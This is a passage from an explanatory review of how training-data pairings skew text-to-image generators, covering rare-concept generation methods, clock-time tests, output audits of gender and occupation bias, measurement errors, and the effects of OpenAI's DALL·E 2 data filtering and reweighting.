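| 1.00 | 48.6% |

The role of completeness is less clear here, because three incomplete sets did better than the complete set with the lowest balance, reaching 19 to 26%.

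The text encoder can also cause reversed relations. The team trained classifiers to identify each noun's position from the encoded caption. With CLIP's text encoder, the classifiers memorized their training examples but failed on new ones. With T5, a language model that some newer generators use as an encoder, they were almost perfect. A generator that relies on CLIP alone may therefore receive nearly the same input for "horse riding astronaut" and "astronaut riding horse", which rebalancing its own training pictures would not fully correct.

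### Recognizing rare pairs

The most precise link between pair counts and performance comes from a test of image recognition. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie built the test from 200,000 pairs of concepts. Each pair combined an object category from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with something that could appear alongside it. The pairs ranged from ones that often share a caption in LAION-400M to ones that never do. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and FLUX.1-dev generated the image. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was then tested on naming the ImageNet object.

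CLIP's accuracy rose with the pair's PMI, which measures how often two concepts appear together relative to chance, with a correlation of 0.97. CLIP was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The same broom is therefore harder for CLIP to recognize beside an object it rarely appears with. The correlation must describe average accuracy over many images with similar PMI, since CLIP gets each image either right or wrong, so it is of little use for predicting the result on any particular image.

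The gap barely narrowed with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 in the largest. The chatbot LLaVA, which relies on CLIP, had gaps of about 15 points on two sets of questions about pictures.

FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from 2024, could apparently handle many pairings that almost never appear on the web. Qu and Xie used it to generate all 200,000 of their test images, and they report that it produced realistic images even for low-PMI pairs. One of their captions put a blueberry muffin on a vintage rifle.

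The researchers didn't publish a count of how many generated pictures showed both concepts. If FLUX.1-dev left out or distorted objects more often in rare pairs, some of CLIP's errors would be due to bad pictures rather than to CLIP itself. To reduce this problem, the researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75 and the gap to 10 points, so the effect is still present when the main object is photographed rather than generated.

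The test is also lenient because the generator only has to place a muffin near a rifle, which is easier than making a rifle out of muffins or showing the muffin firing it. Generators seem to have much less trouble with objects that rarely appear together than with rare attributes and reversed roles.

### Switching prompts during denoising

Several methods help an existing generator produce rare pairings without retraining it. Many of them exploit the order in which an image forms. The first denoising steps set the layout and main colours, the next ones set shapes and positions, and the last ones add fine detail. Later steps can't undo the layout, but they can still change a lot within it.

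Rare-to-Frequent (R2F), a method from 2024, starts with a more common concept that has the unusual attribute. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a bearded apple", for which a language model picks out "bearded" and suggests "a bearded person". R2F uses the common prompt for part of the denoising and the original prompt for the rest. The beard then has a good chance of appearing, but other human features can also appear and distort the apple. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes a variant that moves gradually from frequent to rare prompts.

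Huberman and colleagues designed Stage-Aware Prompting for contradictory scenes. Their example is "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". Given the full prompt from the start, FLUX.1 commits to a night sky with a moon within the first few steps, because wolves and bats usually come with one. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and explains which concepts conflict.
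2. It writes up to three prompts for successive stages, replacing the troublesome concepts with harmless ones of similar shape. Here the first prompt has a dog and a bird.
3. The generator starts with the dog and the bird at midday, which fixes a daytime scene with one animal on the ground and another in the air.
4. The program switches to the original prompt while the details are still open, and the dog becomes a wolf and the bird a bat.

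The substitute has to have the right shape. When the researchers used a rat as the substitute instead of a bird, the early layout had nothing in the air, and the final image showed a sitting wolf with bat wings.

They tested the method on 100 hard prompts from Whoops!, a collection of scenes that defy common sense, and on 40 contradictory prompts of their own. GPT-4o rated each picture from 1 to 5, and they multiplied the ratings by 20. FLUX.1's average rose from 44.3 to 62.1 on the hard prompts and from 57.2 to 66.2 on the contradictory ones. Its average on ordinary prompts barely changed (93.5 before and 93.1 after). The method needs one extra call to a language model per prompt.

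Bad substitutes caused 63% of the remaining failures, and correcting them by hand often solved the problem. A further third came from things FLUX.1 could not draw however the prompt was worded, such as an empty swimming pool.

### Strengthening the unusual attribute

RADIANCE, a method by Ni and colleagues, checks the picture while it forms. For "a thorny dolphin", the generator first makes one reference picture of a dolphin and one of thorns. After each denoising step, RADIANCE estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP to compare it with both references. If the thorns are fading in the early steps, it pushes the next step towards the thorn picture and away from the dolphin picture. If the dolphin is fading, it does the opposite. Otherwise, it makes no change.

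The team tested it on RareBench, a set of rare prompts in eight categories with 40 prompts each. GPT-4o again scored the pictures, and all three rows use Stable Diffusion 3.5:

| Method | RareBench score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 75.9 | 7.36 |
| R2F | 81.7 | 7.38 |
| RADIANCE | 84.7 | 9.34 |

RADIANCE takes 27% longer than the plain generator, even with its checks running in parallel. Running them one after another would raise the time to 16.48 seconds. The method also relies on CLIP to assess unusual pictures, and Qu and Xie found that CLIP is weakest on such pictures.

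Jiang and colleagues instead extended the guidance rule. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompt and an empty prompt. Their method, CI-Diff, adds a second difference, between the rare prompt and a plain version of it:

combined prediction = ordinary guidance + s × ("a hairy octopus" − "an octopus")

Everything the two prompts share cancels out, and what remains is roughly the effect of "hairy". In terms of probabilities, the added term multiplies the weight of each image by

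[p(image | hairy octopus) / p(image | octopus)]^s

This is approximate, for the same reasons as with ordinary guidance. Suppose the prompt "a hairy octopus" produces hair in 20% of pictures and "an octopus" does in 1%. With s = 1 and no other guidance, the weights are 0.2 × (0.2 / 0.01) = 4 for hair and 0.8 × (0.8 / 0.99) = 0.65 for no hair, so hair appears in 86% of pictures. This exaggeration is useful here, though the same kind can enlarge occupational skews.

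The team found that s = 5 worked best overall, while at 9 the octopus lost its shape. To prevent such distortions, the program also takes the outline of an ordinary octopus from a reference picture and makes the generator follow it for most of the steps. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, CI-Diff raised the RareBench score for unusual properties from 80 to 93 and for unusual actions from 76.5 to 91. Strengthening a word such as "hairy" does little to determine which object goes on the left, and the score for relations between objects rose only from 74 to 76.5. RADIANCE also did relatively poorly on relations, scoring slightly below R2F.

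Scores from the two papers aren't comparable. For unusual properties, Ni and colleagues cite the original R2F paper's score of 89.4 for R2F on Stable Diffusion 3.0, while Jiang and colleagues measured 78.0. That 11.4-point difference is much larger than the three-point difference between R2F and RADIANCE.

*DCR* (2026) describes a related approach for prompts like "a snowy beach". The method drops the rare element from the prompt to find what the generator would produce by default, then removes the part of the guidance that points toward that default.

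All these methods need access to the denoising steps. Users of commercial generators can usually change only the prompt or attach a picture.

### Clocks in 2026

Watches in advertisements almost always show ten past ten, and so do most clocks in generated images. Clocks make a good test because the angles of the two hands show whether the generator followed the prompt. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image generators in October 2026. Each picture had to show three clocks, and two AI models read the dials without being told which generator or prompt had produced them. Their readings matched on 96% of the dials, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest.

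When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed ten past ten in 67% of the images. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the images, allowing the minute hand an error of up to five minutes. Describing the positions of the hands in words did not help, with all three clocks right in 30% of the images. When a simple drawing of the three dials was added to that description, the figure was 75%, excluding two models that don't accept drawings.

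These averages hide enormous differences between models:

| Model | Dials at 10:10, no time given | All clocks right, time in digits | All clocks right, with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
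| Flux.3 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The two GPT models and Seedream 5 Pro also got all 18 images right on a second platform when the prompt gave the time in digits. The best generators of 2026 therefore no longer have trouble with clocks, but several other current models still fail every time.

How strongly a model favors a default time doesn't predict whether it can follow a stated one. Seedream 5 Pro almost always shows ten past ten when the prompt doesn't specify a time, yet it follows a stated time without error. Ideogram 4.5 has hardly any such default and still gets stated times wrong. A model's defaults and its ability to follow explicit prompts are partly separate, so they need separate tests.

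Some models can write the requested time as text but don't set the watch's hands to match. In a pilot test, Seedream 4 4K printed the requested times in the date windows of three watches but set all the hands to ten past ten. Training captions may be partly responsible, since few are likely to mention the time on a watch. Cazzaniga calls it plausible that the problem originates in training data but didn't test this.

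*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. The researchers tested older models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which set fewer than 1% of clocks correctly. Both hands had to be within 6 degrees of the correct position, which is one minute for the minute hand. This standard was much stricter than Cazzaniga's, so the difference between the two success rates doesn't measure progress between model generations. The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 10,406 clock pictures with known times. These covered 712 of the 720 possible times on a 12-hour dial, counted to the minute, and ten past ten was not overrepresented.

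When the time was written in the prompt as ordinary words and the text encoder stayed fixed, this extra training on many varied examples had no effect, and accuracy stayed below 1%. When the model received the angles of the two hands as numbers instead, training on the same pictures raised accuracy to between 63 and 78%, depending on which program read the clocks.

The same approach worked for fractions of a pizza and other round objects. Without it, the older models came within 0.1 of the requested fraction about 20% of the time, roughly the same as random guessing. With the angles expressed as numbers, the figure was 89.5%.

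## How can skewed pairings be found when the training data is secret?

Outsiders can't count the pairings in a secret dataset, but they can count the pairings in the pictures a generator makes. Such an output audit has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, such as "a photo of an engineer" and the same phrase for other occupations.
2. Generate many images for each prompt, starting from different random noise each time.
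3. Run a program that detects the concepts in each image, such as "woman", "helmet" or "wheelchair".
4. Count how often each concept and each pair of concepts appears.
5. Compare the counts with a baseline, such as an even split, workforce figures or the output for another prompt.

None of these steps needs access to the model's internals, so an audit also works on commercial generators that only accept prompts.

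### Counting pairs in generated images

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, turned these steps into a general tool called Concept2Concept. Many earlier audits measured a fixed attribute of each picture, such as the person's gender, and could not detect anything else. Concept2Concept usually uses Florence-2, a model that captions an image and draws a box around each thing it recognizes, without a fixed list of categories. The boxes let a person check what the model labeled a "stick" or "glasses".

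With N prompts and K images per prompt, the frequency of a concept c is

P(c) = (images in which the detector finds c) / (N × K)

and the co-occurrence of two concepts c and d is

P(c, d) = (images in which the detector finds both) / (N × K)

A detector that finds 500 different concepts produces 124,750 possible pairs, so the auditor needs a way to rank them. The paper suggests three measures from association mining, a set of methods for finding items that often go together, for example in shopping baskets. Their standard definitions are

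support(c, d) = P(c, d)

confidence(c → d) = P(c, d) / P(c)

lift(c, d) = P(c, d) / (P(c) × P(d))

Support is the pair frequency, confidence is the conditional frequency, and the logarithm of lift is the PMI.

In a test with SDXL-Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, about 60% of the pictures of people jogging contained a woman, while about 80% of those of people running contained a man. Suppose an auditor generates 200 pictures for each word, and every picture shows one person:

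| | Woman | Man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Running | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 160 | 240 | 400 |

The support of "jogging" and "woman" is 120/400, or 0.30. The confidence from "jogging" to "woman" is 120/200, or 0.60, and from "woman" to "jogging" it is 120/160, or 0.75. The lift is 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 1.5, so women appear with jogging 1.5 times as often as they would by chance.

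Lift depends on which other prompts the auditor included. If the auditor adds 200 pictures of nurses, all of them women, women appear in 360 of 600 pictures. The lift of "jogging" and "woman" then falls to 0.2 / (0.333 × 0.6) = 1, which indicates no association, although the pictures of joggers haven't changed and the confidence stays at 0.60. Unlike in a web dataset, the overall frequency of women in an audit depends on the auditor's choice of prompts, so confidence is the safer measure for comparing audits.

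Concept2Concept also calculates how much a concept's frequency varies between prompts, by dividing the standard deviation of its frequencies by their average. For "woman" in the original table, the two frequencies are 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A value near zero means that the concept, perhaps "shoe", appears about equally often whatever the prompt, while a high value means that particular words in the prompt trigger it.

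Because the detector has no fixed list, it can find pairings that nobody thought to look for. When Abdel Magid and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "a person with a disability", nearly all 100 images contained a wheelchair. People with a limb difference usually wore shorts, and "shorts" unexpectedly co-occurred with "stick" because the model drew branch-like sticks, perhaps as crutches.

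The team also audited collections of generated images. In a synthetic version of ImageNet, the category "turnstile" contained pictures of a band called Turnstile, and "redbone", a breed of dog, contained pictures of people. Samples from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of images that users had preferred, contained sexualized pictures of women and child sexual abuse material. For some of the sexualized pictures, users had not asked for nudity in their prompts, so a keyword filter on prompts would have missed them. The dataset's creators took it offline after the team reported this.

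### Letting a language model choose the comparisons

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to choose which attributes to compare. Given the prompt "a philosopher", GPT-3.5 lists attributes that might be skewed, such as gender, culture or facial expression. It then writes counterfactual prompts that each change one attribute, such as a prompt for a Native American philosopher. The generator makes 48 images for the original prompt and for each counterfactual, and another model answers questions about every image.

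TIBET compares the two sets of answers by counting concepts. For each concept, it takes the smaller and the larger of the two counts, and the similarity is the sum of the smaller counts divided by the sum of the larger ones. Here is an invented example:

| Prompt | Man | Woman | Book | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 40 | 8 | 20 | – |
| Male philosopher | 48 | 0 | 16 | 56/76 = 0.74 |
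| Female philosopher | 0 | 48 | 24 | 28/112 = 0.25 |

The original pictures are much more like the male set. TIBET summarizes this with the mean absolute deviation of the similarities, scaled to run from 0 (all counterfactuals are equally similar) to 1 (only one has any similarity). With two counterfactuals, this is the difference between their similarities, here 0.49. The books also affect the score, so it doesn't measure only gender.

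For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the culture, gender and facial expression of philosophers had the highest scores, and the labelling model classified most of the philosophers as Greek. Across 11 occupations, the average similarity to the male versions was 0.56 and to the female versions 0.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 for version 2.1. The paper presents this as a sign of lower gender bias in the newer model. But a skew towards women in one occupation cancels a skew towards men in another, so the averages could move closer together even if no single occupation became more balanced.

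When people judged the attributes for 100 prompts, they agreed with 90% of the language model's choices. The model found 87% of the social attributes that people considered relevant, but only 54% of all relevant attributes, so it is less reliable for incidental pairings, such as programmers with glasses. The bias scores had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own rankings, so they can help decide what to check first but can't replace human review.

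### Skew, additions and omissions

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, took a broader view of bias. Their tool, Try Before You Bias, has a captioning model describe each picture and compares the objects in the caption with those in the prompt. It measures three things:

- **Distribution bias** is about how evenly the unrequested objects occur. The program sorts them by count, rescales the counts so that the most common object gets 1 and the rarest 0, and calculates the area under the resulting curve. Counts of 11, 11, 11 and 1 give an area of 2.5, while 11, 2, 2 and 1 give 0.7. Despite the name, a larger value means less bias.
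- **Jaccard hallucination** covers both invented and missing objects. If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture shows an apple on a tree, the two lists share one object out of three, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- **Miss rate** is the share of pictures that a classifier does not recognize as what the prompt asked for.

The area also grows with the number of different objects, so a generator that adds a lot of varied clutter can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. As a check, the team planted a preference for McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola in several generators, and the area shrank as the planted bias strengthened.

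In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the same team applied the tool to 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. Each model drew 100 random objects three times. The team combined the three measures into one score, on which lower values mean less bias:

score = −[ln(area) + ln(1 − hallucination) + ln(1 − miss rate)]

General-purpose models averaged −1.60 and photorealistic ones −1.59, compared with −1.16 for art models and −1.15 for animation models. The paper reports that general-purpose models improved over time while art and animation models got steadily worse. Hobbyists often build art and animation models to produce one style or character whatever the prompt, so much of this "bias" is deliberate. The trend lines run to January 2026, but the last year is extrapolated.

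The official Stable Diffusion releases show how uneven the improvement was:

| Model | Release | Area (higher is more even) | Hallucination | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | 11.7 | 0.56 | −1.64 |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | 11.8 | 0.53 | −1.69 |
| XL | July 2023 | 8.7 | 0.51 | −1.45 |
| 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 11.6 | 0.49 | −1.77 |
| 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 14.0 | 0.50 | −1.94 |

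Hallucination fell from version 1.4 to 3.5, but the spread of unrequested objects clearly improved only in 3.5 Medium. Version XL had a worse combined score than the original.

These results provide little evidence about social pairings, because the prompts named random objects. A generator could stop adding trees to pictures of apples and still draw nearly all engineers as men. Gupta and Brown did measure gender, and found that all four generations of Stable Diffusion they tested still showed women at rates far below their share of the workforce.

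### Changing the context

Most audits use plain prompts that name one occupation, but users often add clothes, objects and places, which have their own pairings. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, tested 36 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 images per occupation, adding phrases such as "wearing a scarf" or "carrying a briefcase". They measured gender skew with a score that is 0 for an even split and rises with the imbalance.

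A scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while a briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries and other mostly female roles. The colour of a hat also changed the skew. Green hats strengthened it for assistants and weakened it for farmers and guards.

Averaged over occupations, the score was 0.69 both with and without the additions, but individual occupations changed a great deal:

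| Occupation | Plain prompt | With added objects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |

An audit that reported only the average would have concluded that context doesn't matter.

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) varied the place and activity described in image prompts. They wrote 1,656 prompts covering 92 occupations. Each prompt gave no context, a typical context, or an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image generated 66,240 images in total, and GPT-5-mini labelled 30 attributes in each.

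For many occupations, the gender of the people shown hardly changed with the context, though scenery and framing changed more. Depending on the generator, 98 to 100% of dancers and 99% of nurses were women, and 94 to 100% of mechanics were men.

The paper's headline result is that attributes became more concentrated in unrelated contexts. Its measure is

concentration = 1 − entropy / log(number of possible labels)

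The score is 0 when all labels are equally common, which is when entropy is highest, and 1 when every image has the same label. With all occupations pooled, the average score rose from 0.452 without context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts. When the team calculated the score for each occupation first and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

The concentration for pooled images can rise while the average for single occupations falls. Suppose half the occupations produce 90% men and the other half 90% women. The pooled images are then evenly split, with a concentration of 0, while each occupation has a concentration of 0.53. If an unrelated context moves every occupation to 80% men, both values become 0.28. Kolli and colleagues give the same explanation, that unrelated contexts pull different occupations towards a shared default. The result does not mean that a doctor in a park looks more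 stereotypical than a doctor in a hospital.

Another of their measures divides a label's overall frequency by one plus its range across contexts, in percentage points, so even tiny changes lower the score sharply. If 99% of nurses are women and one differing image in 60 makes the range 1.7 points, the score is about 37, compared with 100 for a perfect result. The paper also reports that 93% of occupation-label pairings did not change significantly with the wording of the prompt. But the average label appeared in only about 1% of images, and a statistical test can rarely detect a change in such a rare label.

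Context shifted the gender of nurses in one study but not in the other. Clothes and hand-held objects may have stronger gender associations than places, or the newer generators may have more rigid defaults than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Running both sets of prompts on the same models would distinguish between these explanations.

### Looking inside an open model

Some developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so researchers can examine the network itself as well as count the pictures it generates. In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) measured which parts of a picture respond to a given word inside the network, even if the word isn't in the prompt. They mapped the most responsive areas for an occupation and for gender, then divided the area where the two maps overlapped by the total area they covered. They tested 20 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with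 100 images per occupation.

The average overlap was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race, while two random areas that each cover 30% of a picture would overlap by about 0.18. An existing correction that alternates demographic terms in the prompt reduced the gap between the shares of men and women from 59 to 14 percentage points, but the gender overlap rose slightly, to 0.393. A model can therefore produce a balanced set of pictures while still connecting the two concepts internally.

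The overlap may not itself be a bias. All the prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" someone, so both gender and occupation would naturally appear in the face. I would treat the overlap as a clue about how the model works, and measure what users get by counting the men and women in the images.

### Errors that can undo an audit

The wording of a prompt can change whether a model draws mostly men or mostly women. When Seshadri and colleagues generated images of attorneys, 9% were women if the prompt asked for a portrait and 65% if it asked for an attorney at work. The same change in wording raised the share of women from 2.0% to 59.3% for physicians and from 26.9% to 91.7% for pharmacists. Newer commercial models are also sensitive to wording. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested four neutral prompts and found that Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women with all of them,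 while GPT Image 1.5 leaned towards men but drew mostly women for "someone".

An auditor can also search for wordings that give a strong skew. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) reports a test with pictures of several people. Men made up 61% of the faces when an ordinary language model wrote the prompts, and 78% when a program searched for male-skewed ones. This kind of search helps find problems, but it overstates how often ordinary users will meet them. An audit meant to describe typical use should fix its prompts in advance and report the results for each one separately.

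The labelling program can introduce a pairing of its own. Suppose 20 of 100 generated engineers are women, and the program labels eight of them as men because they wear hard hats. The audit then reports 12% women, and generating more images doesn't help, because the program makes the mistake at the same rate. Chinchure and colleagues simulated an 18% error rate in their labels and found that their bias scores changed by only 13%. But they assumed that errors were random, whereas a program that relies on hard hats makes more errors for some occupations than for others. Having people label a sample from each occupation would reveal these differences, while a single accuracy figure for the whole audit could hide them.

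Many programs that label gender in images allow only two genders, so they assign every ambiguous figure to one of them. *Beyond Content* (2025) allowed a third answer, "neither", for 28,800 images generated from prompts in several languages. The share of "neither" averaged 0.4% for English prompts but reached 8.9% for Italian ones. A program with only two labels could therefore shift the measured share of men or women for Italian prompts by up to 8.9 percentage points.

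Discarding unclear images avoids forced guesses but can distort the reported shares. Suppose an auditor generates 100 images and discards 30, and 49 of the remaining 70 show men. The auditor reports 70% men, but the true share would be 49% if all the discarded images showed women and 79% if they all showed men. If auditors report the number of discarded images for each prompt, readers can calculate this range.

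Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated two earlier audits of occupations. In one, they found 28.4% women, close to the original 31.1%. They failed to replicate the other, an audit with Try Before You Bias, finding 19.6% women instead of 31.6%. They think the likely cause is that many images for the second audit contained no detectable person. A program that has to assign a gender to every image will assign one even when the image shows no person, and two programs may assign different ones.

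Sample size is the easiest error to calculate. The usual 95% interval for a share p in n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 70% of the images show men, the interval is:

| Images | Interval | Where a study used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | Gupta and Brown, per occupation for GPT-image-1 |
| 48 | ±13 points | Chinchure and colleagues, per prompt |
| 100 | ±9 points | Chakraborty and colleagues, per occupation |
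| 500 | ±4 points | Seshadri and colleagues, per occupation and prompt |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | Gupta and Brown, per Stable Diffusion model |

Halving the interval takes four times as many images, which is why Gupta and Brown call their comparison with GPT-image-1 exploratory. The formula also understates the error for rare results. If none of 100 pictures shows a woman, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true share of women could still be as high as about 3%.

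The interval covers only the random differences between images from the same prompt. With 500 images, each result for attorneys is accurate to within about four points, yet the results differ by 56 points. An audit that checks thousands of pairs will also flag some by chance. Testing 10,000 pairs at the usual 5% level will flag about 500 even if none is actually skewed.

### Where did the skew come from?

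An auditor can't tell from a generator's pictures alone what caused a skew in them. For example, if a careful audit finds that 90% of the engineers in the pictures are men, training data in which 90% of engineers are men would explain the result. According to the approximate formula for guidance, so would data with 75% men and a guidance scale of 2. A text encoder that places "engineer" close to "man" could have the same effect, as could a service that rewrites the prompt before the generator receives it.

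Researchers with access to the model can test whether the sampler or the guidance scale contributes to a skew by changing only that setting and keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. Comparing different models is not enough. In the audit of 103 models, the average bias score ranged from −1.82 to −1.22 depending on the sampler, but the models with different samplers also had different training, so the sampler may not be responsible for the difference.

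The encoder is harder to isolate, even for Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's training data is secret.

An auditor of a closed service can usually change only the prompt. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 may have opposite gender defaults because of their training images, their encoders or a hidden instruction, and any of these could produce the same pictures.

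## Does filtering the training data reduce bias or add to it?

Filtering can reduce bias or add to it, and in the best-documented case it made a skew worse. Developers filter web data to remove sexual or violent pictures, mismatched captions and ugly images. But filters remove whole images, so a filter meant to remove one concept also removes whatever appears alongside it.

The effect of filtering on a pairing depends on how many images of each group remain. If a filter keeps 80% of the female nurses in the toy dataset and 95% of the male ones, 320 women and 570 men are left, and women's share falls from 40% to 36%. This could happen even if the filter was designed only to detect bare skin, not gender or nursing.

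### The DALL·E 2 case

In a 2022 post, OpenAI explained how it filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its generator DALL·E 2. It built classifiers for sexual and violent images, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples per category. People then labelled the images that were hardest to classify, and OpenAI retrained the classifiers on those labels. It set the thresholds to catch nearly everything harmful, even if that meant many false alarms, because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rules.

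To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. For the prompt "military protest", it almost never drew guns. But for "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men.

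OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI took this as large-scale confirmation of what it had seen in the pictures.

The filters would reduce women's share of CEO images only slightly. Assume that women made up 30% of these images before filtering (OpenAI published no figure). Of 100 such images, the filters would leave 30 × 0.86 = 25.8 women and 70 × 0.94 = 65.8 men, so women's share would fall to about 28%. That change would be too small to notice in a page of samples. For the share to fall to 5%, the filters would have to keep female CEOs at about one eighth of the rate for male CEOs.

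The filters may have removed a far larger share of the pictures of female CEOs than of women in general. The 14% is an average over all pictures with "woman" in the caption, from swimwear to passport photos, and the figure for a particular pairing can be very different. The caption count also misses pictures whose captions don't state gender, which matter most for a prompt like "a ceo". Still, a filter on sex and violence seems unlikely to remove business portraits, and for this explanation to hold, it would have to have removed nearly nine in ten pictures of female CEOs.

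A smaller loss could be enough if guidance then enlarged it. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt from the rest of the data, so it adds little unless the filters remove a larger share of female CEOs than of other women. Suppose they remove 30% of the female CEOs, and women and men were equally common overall before filtering. Without guidance, women's share of CEOs falls from 30% to 24%. At a guidance scale of 3, the approximate formula gives a fall from 7% to 4%.

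Chance may have contributed too. OpenAI didn't report how many CEO pictures it generated, and it compared only one training run of each kind. If women's true share were 28%, a set of nine pictures would show no women about one time in 20. The caption counts show that the filters disproportionately removed images of women, but not how that led to nearly all-male pictures of CEOs.

### Why the filters removed more women

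OpenAI suggested two reasons why filtering removed more images of women than of men. The web may show women in sexual contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would have this effect, or the classifiers may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women.

There is some evidence for both. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg News finding that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. A filter that removed exactly those captions would delete a fifth of the examples for that word.

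Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested the second explanation on three classifiers that researchers use to detect "not safe for work" (NSFW) images. They ran them on about 22,700 photographs from two public datasets, Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) and MSCOCO, and treated all of these photographs as harmless. Every flag therefore counted as a mistake:

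| Classifier | Women flagged, GCC | Men flagged, GCC | Women flagged, MSCOCO | Men flagged, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The CLIP-classifier, which LAION supplied for filtering LAION-5B, flagged women 28 times as often as men on GCC. Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. The team masked parts of the pictures to see what had triggered the flag and found that the classifier relied mainly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, it responded to a woman's face rather than to the much less clothed man beside her.

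Filtering can also remove images of neutral concepts. CLIP-distance, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to check finished pictures, flags images that are too close to any of 17 undisclosed concepts. It flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. A developer who used it to filter training data would remove some harmless pictures of food along with the pornography.

OpenAI's classifiers are private, so these results make its second explanation plausible but can't confirm it. They also don't solve the CEO puzzle, because even if the filters had removed 18.5% of the female CEOs and 0.7% of the male ones, women's share would have fallen only from the assumed 30% to 26%.

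### Repairing the damage with weights

OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others in the loss. OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, leaving two thirds cats and one third dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which categories a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had it guess which dataset each image came from. Its estimate, P(unfiltered | image), gives the weight:

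weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If an image has an estimated probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its probability of coming from the filtered one is 0.2, so its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such images are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, and counting each one four times corrects for the loss. In the pet example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so each dog image gets a weight of 1.5. Cats make up 1/2 and 2/3, so each cat image gets a weight of 0.75. Each dog image therefore counts twice as much as each cat image, which restores the equal split between dogs and cats.

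The classifier has to be fairly weak for this reweighting to work. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of all images and the classifier learns the filter's exact rule. Every surviving image is in both datasets but makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered one, so all the survivors get the same weight, 0.95, and the bias remains. OpenAI wanted a classifier that recognizes broad categories such as "dog" but can't tell which individual dogs the filter would remove, so it used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on top of a small CLIP model.

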